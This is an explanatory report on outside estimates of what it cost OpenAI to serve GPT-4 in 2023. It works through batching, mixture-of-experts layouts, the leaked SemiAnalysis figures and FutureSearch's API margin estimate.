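# What it cost OpenAI to serve GPT-4 in 2023: estimates of hardware cost per token

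## How the cost of a token is worked out, and what GPT-4 sold for at launch

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language models*, an OpenAI price page from 2024, gives the rule of thumb that 1,000 tokens make about 750 English words. Software developers use the model through an API (an interface that lets their programs send it text and get replies) and pay for each token sent and received. OpenAI publishes those prices but has never published what the hardware behind a GPT-4 token cost, and outsiders have been estimating that number since 2023. The best-known estimate, made by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis in July 2023, was about half a cent per 1,000 tokens.

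Any such estimate starts from guesses, because OpenAI withheld the facts it would normally be based on. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, but gives no further detail on its architecture, size or hardware, citing competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models".

The prices, at least, are certain. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the launch announcement, lists two versions, which differ in how much text they can handle at once:

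| Version | Maximum context | Input, per 1,000 tokens | Output, per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 8,192 tokens | $0.03 ($30 per million) | $0.06 ($60 per million) |
| 32k | 32,768 tokens | $0.06 ($60 per million) | $0.12 ($120 per million) |

Microsoft resold the model through its Azure cloud and charged the same four prices from 1 April, according to its *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service*. Output was priced at twice as much as input, and the long version at twice as much as the short one. Serving costs differ in the same directions, for reasons explained below, but the exact factors of two look more like pricing choices than measured costs. Scarcity probably affected the prices too, since a seller short of capacity has reason to charge well above cost. OpenAI put developers on a waiting list and told ChatGPT subscribers that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained".

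### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers set during training. To process one token, the hardware does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It must also fetch the parameters from memory once for each pass through the model. The hardware is a GPU, a graphics processor adapted to this kind of arithmetic, and the main one used in early 2023 was NVIDIA's A100. NVIDIA rates the larger version at 80 GB of memory, about 2 TB per second of memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units) and 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

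*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), a Google study of how to serve very large models, divides the work on a request into two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in a single pass. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with a separate pass for each, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 GB at 16 bits each, so it needs several A100s. Eight A100s can read all the parameters in about 21 milliseconds and, at full speed, do the arithmetic for one token in 0.14 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth therefore limits decode for a single user, and the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. Arithmetic limits prefill for a 1,000-token prompt, because it takes 140 milliseconds while reading the parameters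 still takes 21.

Measurements support this. *SARATHI* (2023), a paper on scheduling the two phases, found that a decode token cost up to 200 times as much as a prefill token when the hardware served one request at a time. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found the same split between the phases on A100s. Small models can be an exception. In *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026), a model of 8 billion parameters, surely smaller than GPT-4, did not keep the chips busy even in prefill when batches were small.

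### Sharing the cost of a read

No provider serves one user at a time if it can help it. Once the parameters have arrived at the arithmetic units, the hardware can use them for many requests, producing one token for each. The number of requests that share a read is the batch size. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the relation into a formula, which in its simplest form (short texts, one chip, every parameter in use) is:

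GPU-seconds per token = the larger of (bytes per parameter × parameters) ÷ (batch size × memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters) ÷ (operations per second)

The first term, reading time, shrinks as the batch grows, while the second, arithmetic, does not. On an A100 at 16 bits, the two are equal at a batch size of about 153, whatever the size of the model. Beyond that point, a larger batch makes users wait longer without making tokens cheaper. If an A100 costs $1 an hour, GPT-3 would cost almost 5 cents per 1,000 output tokens at a batch size of 1, and about 0.03 cents at 153 or more. Because batching alone can change the cost 150-fold, outside estimates depend heavily on what they assume about it.

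Real systems fall short of the formula. *SARATHI* reports that decode became limited by arithmetic only at a batch of 256, which it describes as larger than was practical at the time. Larger batches also make users wait longer. Pope and colleagues ran PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on 64 of Google's own chips. At a batch of 64, each user got a token every 28 milliseconds. At 512, the wait rose to 94 milliseconds, while the chip time per token fell by nearly 60%. (The slower set-up also stored its parameters at 16 bits instead of 8, so the comparison isn't exact.) A chatbot's operator has to balance delay against chip time per token, and nobody outside OpenAI knew what balance it had chosen.

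At the larger batch, PaLM used 76% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed in prefill and 33% in decode, so an output token cost a little over twice as much as an input token. GPT-4's list prices had a similar ratio, though this may be a coincidence.

Batching cannot share all of the work between requests. To write the next token, the model needs intermediate results for all the earlier tokens of the same request. To avoid recomputing them each time, the system stores them in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two kinds of result) and reads them back at every step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that because each request has its own cache, this part of the work stays limited by memory bandwidth however large the batch.

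The caches can take up more memory than the model's parameters. Pope and colleagues describe a model with over 500 billion parameters, in the standard design, serving 512 requests of 2,048 tokens each. Its caches total 3 TB, three times the size of the parameters. That is nearly 6 GB per request, so an otherwise empty 80 GB A100 could hold thirteen of them. Long texts therefore cost more to serve, because their caches take longer to read at each step and leave room for fewer requests in the batch. A request that fills GPT-4's 32k version needs four times the cache of one that fills the 8k version, so the 32k version's doubled price has at least some basis in cost.

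### Mixtures of experts, and models spread over many chips

The calculation so far assumes that every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token uses are called its active parameters. One of the models that Wang and colleagues tested has 30.5 billion parameters and activates 3.3 billion per token, so it needs about a ninth of the arithmetic of an ordinary ("dense") model of the same size.

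The saving in memory traffic is much smaller, because different requests in a batch use different experts. If a model has eight experts and each token is sent to one at random, Erdil's equations give the share of experts that the hardware must read at each step: an eighth for a single request, about two thirds for a batch of eight, and nearly 99% for a batch of 32. At commercial batch sizes, the system therefore reads nearly the whole model. A mixture of experts also needs a larger batch than a dense model before arithmetic becomes the limit, roughly in proportion to the ratio of total to active parameters. It is therefore cheap to run only for a provider with a lot of simultaneous traffic, which OpenAI probably had in 2023.

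A model too large for one chip has to be divided, and there are two main ways to do it. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several chips, which work on it together and then combine their results. This shortens the wait for each token, but the chips must exchange data at every layer. When Wang and colleagues split a model over four A100s this way, communication took more than 60% of decode time.

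Pipeline parallelism divides the model into stages of consecutive layers, assigns each stage to a group of chips, and passes the work from one stage to the next. The chips communicate far less, but a stage sits idle when it has nothing to process. *SARATHI* identifies these gaps, called "bubbles", as one of the two main sources of waste in serving. Erdil sees little reason to use pipelines for serving on NVIDIA hardware unless the model won't otherwise fit in memory.

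### From chips to dollars

All of this engineering ends up in one number, the tokens that a group of GPUs can produce in an hour. The rest is division:

cost per token = (number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour) ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × share of paid hours in use)

As an example with invented figures, ten GPUs at $2 an hour each cost $20 an hour. If they can produce 20 million tokens an hour at full load, but are in use for only half of the hours the provider pays for, they average 10 million tokens an hour. The cost is then $2 per million tokens, or $0.002 per 1,000. If they are in use for only a quarter of the hours, the cost per token doubles.

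Analysts use "utilisation" to mean two things. One is the share of paid hours in which the chips have requests to serve, which is the last term of the formula. The other is the share of peak arithmetic speed that the chips reach while working, such as the 33% for PaLM. The formula already includes this second share in the tokens per hour. An estimate that confuses the two can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

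The price of a GPU-hour is also uncertain. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz compared cloud providers in April 2023 and found that the on-demand price of an A100 varied almost fourfold. Large buyers negotiated their own terms.

This measure of hardware cost leaves out what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4 and on staff. It also leaves out the cost of serving free users, whose tokens use the same chips but bring in no revenue. A paying customer's token can therefore look very profitable while the company as a whole loses money.

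### What outsiders believed before July 2023

Two public calculations from early 2023 use this method, both for OpenAI's older models. The simpler one, by a16z, estimated that GPT-3 needs 350 trillion operations for about 1,000 tokens, which would take an A100 roughly one second at its rated peak. This gave a raw compute cost of $0.0002 to $0.0014 per 1,000 tokens, compared with OpenAI's list price of $0.002. The firm called the calculation oversimplified because memory is usually the bottleneck. The estimate is best read as a minimum, since it assumes the hardware is never idle, either while waiting for data or for lack of customers.

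Patel and Ahmad (2023) tried to model a working service in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, a SemiAnalysis article from 9 February. They estimated that ChatGPT needed 28,936 A100s and cost $694,444 a day in hardware, or 0.36 cents per query. They assumed a dense model of GPT-3's size, 13 million daily users with 15 responses each, 2,000 tokens per response, $1 per GPU-hour, and chips that stood idle half the time. Their estimate works out at about $0.0018 per 1,000 tokens.

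This is nearly six times the floor for GPT-3 at the same $1 an hour. Idle time doubles the cost, and the remaining factor of almost three means that the chips, while busy, ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, close to what Pope and colleagues had measured for decode. Patel and Ahmad assumed 8-bit numbers, for which the A100's peak is twice as high, so the figure is nearer 17% of that peak. The cost per token seems reasonable for a model of that size. The daily total is less certain, because an average response of 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words, sounds long for a chatbot. Patel and Ahmad called the exercise "tricky" and asked readers to challenge their assumptions.

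Neither calculation applied to GPT-4, whose list price was 15 times that $0.002 for input and 30 times for output. Outsiders could not tell how much of the increase was cost and how much was margin. In January, before the launch, *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) had argued that dense models were approaching a practical limit and that GPT-4 would use other techniques to get past it. The February article added that OpenAI's next architecture would cut costs substantially. Yet by late April, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT reportedly cost over $600,000 daily to run* (2023), Patel was warning that GPT-4 might cost much more to run than the model before it. The two views are compatible because a mixture of experts can be far cheaper to serve than a dense model with the same total number of parameters and still cost several times as much as GPT-3.

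## The July 2023 estimate of half a cent per 1,000 tokens

SemiAnalysis published an estimate for GPT-4 on 10 July 2023, five months after its ChatGPT estimate. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) estimated that the 8k version cost $0.0049 per 1,000 tokens ($4.90 per million) to run on A100s and $0.0021 ($2.10 per million) on NVIDIA's newer H100s. They credited "many sources" without naming any. The figures were behind a paywall, but The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reported that the details were on Twitter and Pastebin by the next day.

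Patel and Wong don't always separate what their sources told them from what they worked out themselves. They call one part of the design "allegedly quite simple" and introduce the layout of the serving hardware with "our understanding is". They qualify the cost with "we believe" and give no calculation. The estimate probably came from a simulator of model performance. Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* that SemiAnalysis had been building the simulator for about a year and a half by April 2024.

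### The model and the cluster

The article describes GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, spread over a cluster of 128 GPUs:

| Feature | Estimate by Patel and Wong |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion |
| Layers | 120 |
| Experts | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each |
| Experts used per token | 2 |
| Parameters that every token uses | about 55 billion |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion |
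| Serving cluster | 128 A100s |
| Division of the model | 8-way tensor parallelism, 16-way pipeline parallelism |
| Batch size | regularly above 4,000 |

The parts add up. Sixteen experts and the shared parameters come to 1,831 billion, and two experts and the shared parameters to 277 billion.

In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, had already described GPT-4 as having eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the machine-learning library PyTorch, wrote on Twitter that he "might have heard the same". The Decoder reported both remarks and noted that OpenAI had made no statement. Hotz's total of 1.76 trillion parameters is almost the same as SemiAnalysis's, so both accounts may come from the same people. But the size of each expert affects the cost. If each token used two of Hotz's larger experts, GPT-4 would have at least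 440 billion active parameters and need about 60% more arithmetic per token than in SemiAnalysis's account.

In the SemiAnalysis account, the model's layers are split into consecutive blocks across 16 servers, and the eight A100s in each server share the work on each layer. Each GPU therefore holds about 14 billion parameters, which take up 28 GB at 16 bits each or 14 GB at 8 bits. Even the smaller A100, with 40 GB of memory, would have some space left for KV caches. Since 120 layers don't divide evenly among 16 servers, Patel and Wong suppose that the first server holds fewer layers because it also handles the incoming text. OpenAI ran several such clusters in different data centres.

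They also explain why OpenAI stopped at 16 experts, even though research had found that models with 64 to 128 learned better. One reason was that a model with many experts is harder to train reliably, and another was that it costs more to serve. If 4,000 requests each use two of 16 experts, each expert handles about 500 requests at a time. With 64 experts, each would handle only 125, which is below the batch of about 153 at which an A100 becomes limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. Few companies had enough traffic to reach that batch size even with 16 experts.

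### Why a dense model would have been too slow

Patel and Wong start from the user. They put ordinary reading speed at about 250 words a minute and the fastest at about 1,000, and convert these to 8.33 and 33.33 tokens per second. (This assumes two tokens per word. By OpenAI's own rule of thumb the figures would be nearer 5.6 and 22.)

It would be hard to run a dense model of GPT-4's size at even the lower speed, because the hardware has to read every parameter for each new token. At 16 bits, 1.8 trillion parameters take up 3.6 TB. Eight A100s together read about 16 TB per second, so one pass takes 0.225 seconds and the user gets at most 4.4 tokens per second. Reading the KV cache and passing data between chips slow generation further. Patel and Wong calculated that even eight H100s could not serve a dense model of one trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second. They put the practical limit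 for such a server at around 300 billion parameters.

Using 128 GPUs instead of eight makes room for the model and for more users, but it doesn't speed up anyone's answer because, as Patel and Nishball explain, each token has to pass through all the pipeline's stages in turn. Tensor parallelism across more chips would speed up answers in principle, but the fast links in NVIDIA's servers of that generation joined only eight GPUs. When Patel and Nishball simulated GPT-4 on the H200, the H100's successor, extending tensor parallelism beyond eight GPUs cut the throughput of each GPU by about 23%, while the speed for each user rose only from about 6.3 to 6.5 tokens per second.

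According to the July article, the answer to the puzzle is that GPT-4 is sparse, meaning each token uses only part of the model. Eight A100s take 35 milliseconds to read 280 billion parameters at 16 bits, which allows almost 29 tokens per second.

That works for one user but not for thousands, since a large batch brings nearly all the experts into use. SemiAnalysis itself made this point in December 2023, when *Inference Race To The Bottom* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) described mixture-of-experts models, including GPT-4, as "even more bandwidth intensive than dense models". With every expert in use, the speed limit falls back to 4.4 tokens per second at 16 bits. At 8 bits it is 8.7, barely enough for an average reader even if nothing else slows the system down.

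If OpenAI reached reading speed on A100s with large batches, it probably stored the parameters at 8 bits or used another technique. That technique may have been speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. "Reliable folks" had told Patel and Wong that OpenAI used it for GPT-4, but the two weren't sure whether to believe it. Speculative decoding also helps less when batches are large.

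The mixture of experts certainly reduces the amount of arithmetic. Processing a token takes about 0.56 trillion operations, compared with 3.7 trillion in a dense model of the same total size. If both ran at the same share of the chips' peak speed, the dense model would cost 6.6 times as much, or about $0.032 per 1,000 tokens, slightly more than OpenAI charged for input. This is an upper limit, since a dense model would probably run closer to peak speed.

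### Dollars, not cents

The article's text gives the two costs as "$0.0049 cents" and "$0.0021 cents" per 1,000 tokens. Taken literally, the first would be a hundredth of the figure people usually quote. A calculation that Patel and Wong didn't make, but that needs little beyond their own numbers, can show that the unit must be dollars.

The July 2023 analysis priced GPT-4's training at $1 per A100-hour. At that rate, its estimate of $0.0049 per 1,000 tokens pays for 17.6 seconds on one A100, so the chip must average about 57 tokens per second. At 0.56 trillion operations per token, that is 32 trillion operations per second, roughly a tenth of the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion. This utilization is low, but believable for a model whose chips are hard to keep busy.

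If the figure were in cents, an A100 would have only 0.18 seconds to produce 1,000 tokens. That is about 5,700 tokens per second, which would take ten times the chip's 16-bit peak. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would double the peak, but the chip would still be five times too slow. With 8-bit arithmetic, the figure could be in cents only if an A100 cost no more than about 20 cents an hour and ran constantly at full speed.

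The article's training figures support its serving estimate. Patel and Wong estimated that OpenAI spent about $63 million to train GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which also comes to about $0.0049 per 1,000. By their numbers, training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as serving, but the chips ran at 32% to 36% of peak in training and only about 10% in serving, so the cost per token is about the same. Serving could cost a hundredth as much as training only if the chips ran far more efficiently in serving, even though they are less suited to it.

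The July figure is also consistent with SemiAnalysis's older estimate. Patel and Wong put the cost of GPT-4 at three times that of Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. In February, Patel and Ahmad had estimated about $0.0018 per 1,000 tokens for a model of that size, and three times that is $0.0054. GPT-4 has only 1.6 times as many active parameters, and Patel and Wong attribute the rest of the increase to the larger cluster and lower chip utilization. The two estimates support this explanation. The February one implies that the chips averaged about 17% of their peak 16-bit throughput, idle time included, and the July one implies about 10%.

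So "cents" looks like a mistake for "dollars". The article also gives the number of operations per token as 560 trillion, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 560 billion. FutureSearch's *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2024), an outside analysis of OpenAI's API business, also treats the cost as dollars. It puts the implied throughput at about 60 tokens per second per A100, though its own calculation gives only 12.6.

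### How the estimate compares with the price

At launch, OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens for the 8k version of GPT-4. These prices were about six and twelve times the estimated hardware cost on A100s.

These ratios are rough because Patel and Wong give a single cost and don't specify whether it applies to input tokens, output tokens or both. Suppose the figure is an average over equal numbers of each, and an output token costs twice as much as an input token, about the ratio Pope and colleagues measured for PaLM. Input would then cost $0.0033 and output $0.0065 per 1,000 tokens, each 11% of its price.

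The figure might instead be the cost per 1,000 output tokens, including the cost of processing the prompt. A request with 1,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 output tokens would then bring in $0.09 and cost $0.0049, or about 5% of revenue. Depending on the interpretation, the cost could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 16% of revenue at list price, assuming the estimate itself is right.

### Weak points

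The biggest doubt about the estimate concerns idle time. Patel and Wong assume large batches and high utilisation, meaning that the chips have work to do for most of the hours paid for. They warn that this "may be an erroneous assumption" because OpenAI's utilisation was sometimes very poor. They justify it by supposing that OpenAI took serving clusters offline when few people were using GPT-4 and gave the GPUs to researchers training small test models. If OpenAI didn't do this, they write, their cost estimates "would more than double", to over a cent per 1,000 tokens (over $10 per million). That is more than 16% of the output price and 33% of the input price.

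Whether to count those quiet hours is partly a bookkeeping choice, because OpenAI pays for the GPUs either way. Lending them to researchers moves the cost to another budget, and it saves money only if the researchers would otherwise have needed other GPUs.

Patel and Wong state a price per GPU-hour for training but not for serving. Their estimate closely matches the February one, which used $1, and this suggests that they used $1 again. They note that this rate assumes that another company buys the chips, builds the data centre and rents them out. At $2 an hour and the same throughput, the cost would be just under a cent per 1,000 tokens. If idle time doubled that cost, it would reach about 2 cents, which is a third of the output price and two thirds of the input price.

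The batch size is also hard to reconcile with the cost. At 57 tokens per second per GPU, the whole cluster produces about 7,300 tokens per second, or 1.8 for each of 4,000 simultaneous requests. That is far below the reading speed of 8.33 tokens per second. To give 4,000 users that speed, each A100 would have to produce about 260 tokens per second, and at $1 an hour the cost would fall to about $0.0011 per 1,000 tokens. The chips would then be running at nearly half their peak, well above the 33% that Pope and colleagues reached with PaLM, a dense model. Perhaps the 4,000 was a peak, or included prompt tokens waiting for processing. Either way, the system whose cost Patel and Wong estimated couldn't have been serving 4,000 people at reading speed.

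Patel and Wong also leave out the length of a typical request, which matters because longer texts have larger KV caches and so reduce the batch size. According to the article, OpenAI kept the caches small with multi-query attention, in which the parallel parts of each attention layer share one set of stored keys and values. Patel and Wong thought that without it, batches for the 8k version would have been too small to be economical. Even with it, the 32k version could not run on 40 GB A100s, and they give no cost for that version.

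The H100 figure is less reliable than the A100 one. At $2 an hour, the rate Patel and Wong used for training on H100s, a cost of $0.0021 per 1,000 tokens implies about 265 tokens per second per chip. That is 4.7 times the A100's rate, though the H100 has only about 1.7 times the memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis's later articles also conflict with the figure. In December 2023, Patel and Nishball found A100s more cost-effective than H100s for serving Mixtral, a smaller mixture-of-experts model from Mistral. By April 2024, they were making the same claim about serving in general, at least for A100s at the low prices they had reached in late 2022.

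### What has come out since

OpenAI has never confirmed or denied any of this. In April 2024 Patel and Nishball repeated the architecture, with the same 120 layers, 16 experts and 1.831 trillion parameters. That shows SemiAnalysis stood by its account, but it isn't independent evidence.

AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters at the company's conference in March 2024. In the transcript posted by the blogger Rex 五四三, in *黃仁勳講稿|2024 GTC*, however, Huang attributes "approximately 1.8 trillion parameters" to OpenAI's state-of-the-art model without naming it. NVIDIA's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* uses a "GPT 1.8T MoE" model with 16 experts as its worked example, also without mentioning GPT-4.

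As a supplier to OpenAI, NVIDIA was in a good position to know GPT-4's total size and number of experts. It could also have taken the numbers from SemiAnalysis, which had published them eight months before Huang spoke. NVIDIA's statements make these two numbers more likely to be right. They don't show how many requests OpenAI served at once, how long its GPUs stood idle or what it paid for them, and the cost per token depends heavily on all of these.

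Outsiders have had little success measuring such models directly. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) still treats the architecture of OpenAI's models as private and gives only minimum sizes, such as 111 billion parameters for GPT-4.1, a later model.

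## Later estimates and reported margins

In November 2023 a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong asked, *Is OpenAI losing money on each request?* The contributor cited stopwatch tests on Reddit that showed GPT-4 generating 12 to 13 tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, a copy of the model running continuously would bring in $18,935 a year. Ten A100s, enough to hold a model of GPT-3's size at 32 bits per parameter, cost about $180,000, so OpenAI would need nine and a half years to recover the cost of the chips. With other chips, or the cheaper GPT-3.5, the payback period ranged from 2 to 48 years. The contributor suspected a mistake and asked readers to find it.

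The mistake was to treat the speed at which one user receives text as the total output of the hardware. One reply pointed to batching and another to pipelining.

The cluster of 128 A100s that Patel and Wong described costs about $1.12 million a year at $1 per GPU-hour. At the output price, revenue from output tokens alone covers that cost once about 60 users are each receiving 10 tokens per second. Later estimates assume that such a cluster serves hundreds or thousands of users at once.

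The replies refuted the argument, but one respondent still thought OpenAI might be charging less than its current costs, with prices set to match the lower costs it expected soon from better algorithms and cheaper chips.

### FutureSearch's estimate of August 2024

FutureSearch published a much more careful calculation in August 2024. It took GPT-4's architecture from the 2023 leak, so it is not an independent source. It assumes that memory bandwidth limits decode and adds up the time the chips spend reading from memory for each new token.

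Reading the KV cache takes most of that time. FutureSearch estimated the cache at 40 KB per token in each of the 120 layers. Its own queries averaged 2,200 input tokens, which gives about 10 GB per request. Together, eight A100s read 16 TB per second, so they need about 0.0006 seconds to read one request's cache. Reading 280 billion active parameters at 8 bits each takes 0.0175 seconds, but one read serves a batch of 810 requests, the most that fit in the cluster's memory. Reading the parameters therefore adds only 0.00002 seconds per token.

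The total is about 0.00062 seconds per token, or 1,600 tokens per second. Divided among 128 GPUs, that is 12.6 tokens per second per A100, so a million output tokens take 22 A100-hours.

FutureSearch then adjusted the result by judgement. It added 25% because real batching is less smooth than the formula assumes, and 20% in case something other than memory bandwidth was the bottleneck. It took off 15% because SemiAnalysis had arrived at a much higher throughput. Multiplied together, the three adjustments raise the figure to 28 A100-hours.

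At $1.30 per A100-hour, the rate press reports gave for OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, a million output tokens cost $36 at full load ($0.036 per 1,000). To account for idle chips, FutureSearch assumed that OpenAI rented twice its average need to cover daily peaks, and a third more on top of that for three months' growth. The chips would then be in use for 38% of the hours paid for, raising the cost to $96 per million output tokens ($0.096 per 1,000).

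The allowance for daily peaks looks too large. FutureSearch based it on traffic being three times as high at the busiest hour as at the quietest. If traffic rises and falls evenly between the two, the peak is only 1.5 times the average. Utilisation would then be 50%, as Patel and Ahmad assumed for ChatGPT in February 2023, and the cost would be $73.

### Output tokens or all tokens

FutureSearch's estimate of $96 per million output tokens includes the cost of processing the input, so it doesn't imply that OpenAI made a loss, even though OpenAI charged only $60 for those output tokens. FutureSearch assumed nine input tokens for each output token. At GPT-4's launch prices, nine million input tokens would bring in $270 and one million output tokens $60. The estimated cost is therefore 29% of the total revenue of $330.

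The same choice of unit decides how far FutureSearch and Patel and Wong disagree:

| Estimate | Chips busy, per 1,000 tokens | Idle time included, per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch, output tokens only | $0.036 ($36 per million) | $0.096 ($96 per million) |
| FutureSearch, input and output tokens | $0.0036 ($3.60 per million) | $0.0096 ($9.60 per million) |
| Patel and Wong, kind of token not specified | $0.0049 ($4.90 per million) | more than $0.0098 ($9.80 per million) |

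If the 2023 figure is for output tokens, FutureSearch's cost estimate for busy chips is more than seven times as high, and its higher cost per GPU-hour explains only a small part of the gap. If the 2023 figure is an average over all tokens, the two estimates nearly agree. FutureSearch treated SemiAnalysis's throughput as output tokens only.

The nine-to-one ratio comes from 2024, when developers were using newer models that accept much longer prompts. Requests to the original GPT-4 may have contained less input per output token, in which case both the revenue and the cost of a request would have been lower.

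### Checking the derivation

Some of FutureSearch's steps look wrong, though the errors partly cancel. The corrections here are this report's own, and combine FutureSearch's inputs with the layout that SemiAnalysis described.

The largest error is in how FutureSearch treats the pipeline. It includes the cost of 128 GPUs but the memory bandwidth of only eight, as if 15 of the 16 servers were waiting while one worked. Patel and Nishball explain that each stage of a pipeline works on requests from a separate set of users. All 16 servers can therefore be busy at once, reading a combined 256 TB per second. Users' experience also suggests that 1,600 tokens per second is too low. Shared among 810 requests, it gives each user 2 tokens per second, a sixth of what the testers on Reddit had measured.

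FutureSearch also errs in the other direction by assuming that the chips read only the active parameters. If 810 requests are spread over 16 stages, each server handles about 51 at a time, and with roughly random routing those 51 together use nearly every expert. Each server therefore has to read its full share of the model, which is 114 GB at 8 bits, plus about 33 GB of caches.

That takes 9.2 milliseconds at 16 TB per second. After 16 steps, or 147 milliseconds, every request has gained one token. The cluster produces about 5,500 tokens per second, or 43 per A100. This is more than three times FutureSearch's figure and not far below the 57 that Patel and Wong's cost implies at $1 an hour. A million output tokens would take about 6.5 A100-hours instead of 22.

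Prefill, the processing of input tokens, adds back some of the cost. FutureSearch treated it as negligible, which is hard to defend when each output token comes with nine input tokens. Those nine need about 5 trillion operations, at 0.56 trillion each. An A100 running at half its 16-bit peak processes them in 0.032 seconds. That amounts to 9 A100-hours per million output tokens, which on these assumptions makes prefill more expensive than generating the output.

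The corrected total is about 15 A100-hours, compared with FutureSearch's 22 before its adjustments. At $1.30 an hour and 38% utilisation, that comes to $53 per million output tokens ($0.053 per 1,000), or 16% of the matching revenue at launch prices.

FutureSearch also seems to overestimate the size of the cache. Its figure of 40 KB per token and layer is close to the roughly 43 KB that standard attention would produce at 16 bits if SemiAnalysis's 55 billion shared parameters were spread over 120 layers. It therefore seems not to allow for the multi-query attention that Patel and Wong reported, in which a layer's parallel parts, or heads, all share one set of keys and values. GPT-3 had 96 heads per layer. If GPT-4 had a similar number, sharing would shrink the cache to about a hundredth of the size, and it would hardly affect the cost.

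At a batch of 810, removing the cache reads raises throughput only from 43 to about 55 tokens per second, because most of the time is spent reading the parameters. The greater benefit is room for a larger batch. If reading time were the only limit, a batch of 4,000 requests would allow about 270 tokens per second per A100, though computation would probably keep a real system well below that.

The speed users saw suggests smaller batches. Testers measured 12 to 13 tokens per second, but even in the corrected version each user gets only 6.8, and eight A100s reading 8-bit parameters can't exceed 8.7 if every expert is in use. Speculative decoding or H100s could explain the difference. If OpenAI used neither, it must have kept each stage to about eight requests at a time, so that some experts went unread. Throughput would then be only 12 to 14 tokens per second per A100, close to FutureSearch's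 original figure but for a different reason, and prefill would still add to the cost.

Stopwatch tests from Reddit are limited evidence, and the LessWrong contributor called them the weakest part of the analysis. But they do show that the architecture doesn't guarantee a low cost per token. The cost depends on how fast OpenAI wanted answers to appear.

### From GPT-4's cost to an API margin

FutureSearch mainly sought to estimate the profit of OpenAI's API in June 2024, when most traffic had already moved to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the cheaper successors to GPT-4. It estimated that the API earned $41.3 million in revenue that month and produced 530 billion tokens, 70% of them from GPT-4o. It assumed that GPT-4 Turbo needed 65% less computing per token than the original GPT-4, and that GPT-4o needed 82.5% less. It arrived at a computing cost of about $10.2 million and a gross margin of 75%,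 excluding training and salaries.

Those two savings closely follow OpenAI's prices. Nine million input tokens and one million output tokens cost a developer $330 on the original GPT-4, $120 on GPT-4 Turbo and $60 on GPT-4o at its launch price, which made the later models 64% and 82% cheaper than the original. FutureSearch does not derive the savings separately, and it writes that the price drop from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o probably matched a fall in costs, so it may have inferred the savings from the prices.

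If so, the 75% margin provides little information about 2024. When costs fall in step with prices, the margin stays the same, and the original GPT-4, with costs at 29% of revenue, already had a margin of 71%. The traffic figures don't provide an independent test either. At list prices, 371 billion output tokens from GPT-4o and 159 billion from GPT-4 Turbo, each with nine times as much input, bring in exactly the $41.3 million that FutureSearch started from, so one number was probably calculated from the other.

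The remaining few points of margin come from newer chips. FutureSearch assumed that H100s did a fifth of the work at 60% lower cost, a figure it took from SemiAnalysis. That saving is doubtful, since Patel and Nishball had by then called the A100 the cheaper chip for serving. At the hourly rates in the July 2023 article, even with the H100's extra bandwidth, a bandwidth-limited token would cost about 18% more than on an A100, not 57% less. Without the H100 saving, FutureSearch's margin estimate falls only slightly, to 72%.

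In August 2024 OpenAI halved GPT-4o's input price and cut its output price by a third. FutureSearch attributed the cuts to competition from Anthropic and Meta, so this time it held the cost constant and calculated a margin of 55% once all traffic had moved to the new version.

The number of chips OpenAI rented is less consistent with these margins. FutureSearch calculated that the API needed the equivalent of about 12,300 A100s, including idle time. Willison (2024) quotes a July 2024 press report in which a person with knowledge of OpenAI's rented servers said they were equivalent to 350,000 A100s, about 290,000 of which ran ChatGPT. If the other 60,000 had all served the API, renting them at $1.30 an hour each would have cost $56 million a month, more than the API's estimated revenue. OpenAI may have used many of them for something else or held them in reserve, but a margin based on the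 chips a service needs can be much higher than one based on the chips a company pays for.

FutureSearch graded its own work on 7 August 2026. It had described API revenue as declining from about $500 million a year, which it now called clearly wrong because the API was bringing in about $3.3 billion a year by June 2025. It said it could not grade the 75% and 55% margins because OpenAI has never published a margin for the API alone. It also found that its model lacked a variable for the number of tokens per answer. Later language models reason at length before they reply, so the cost of an answer can rise while the cost of a token falls.

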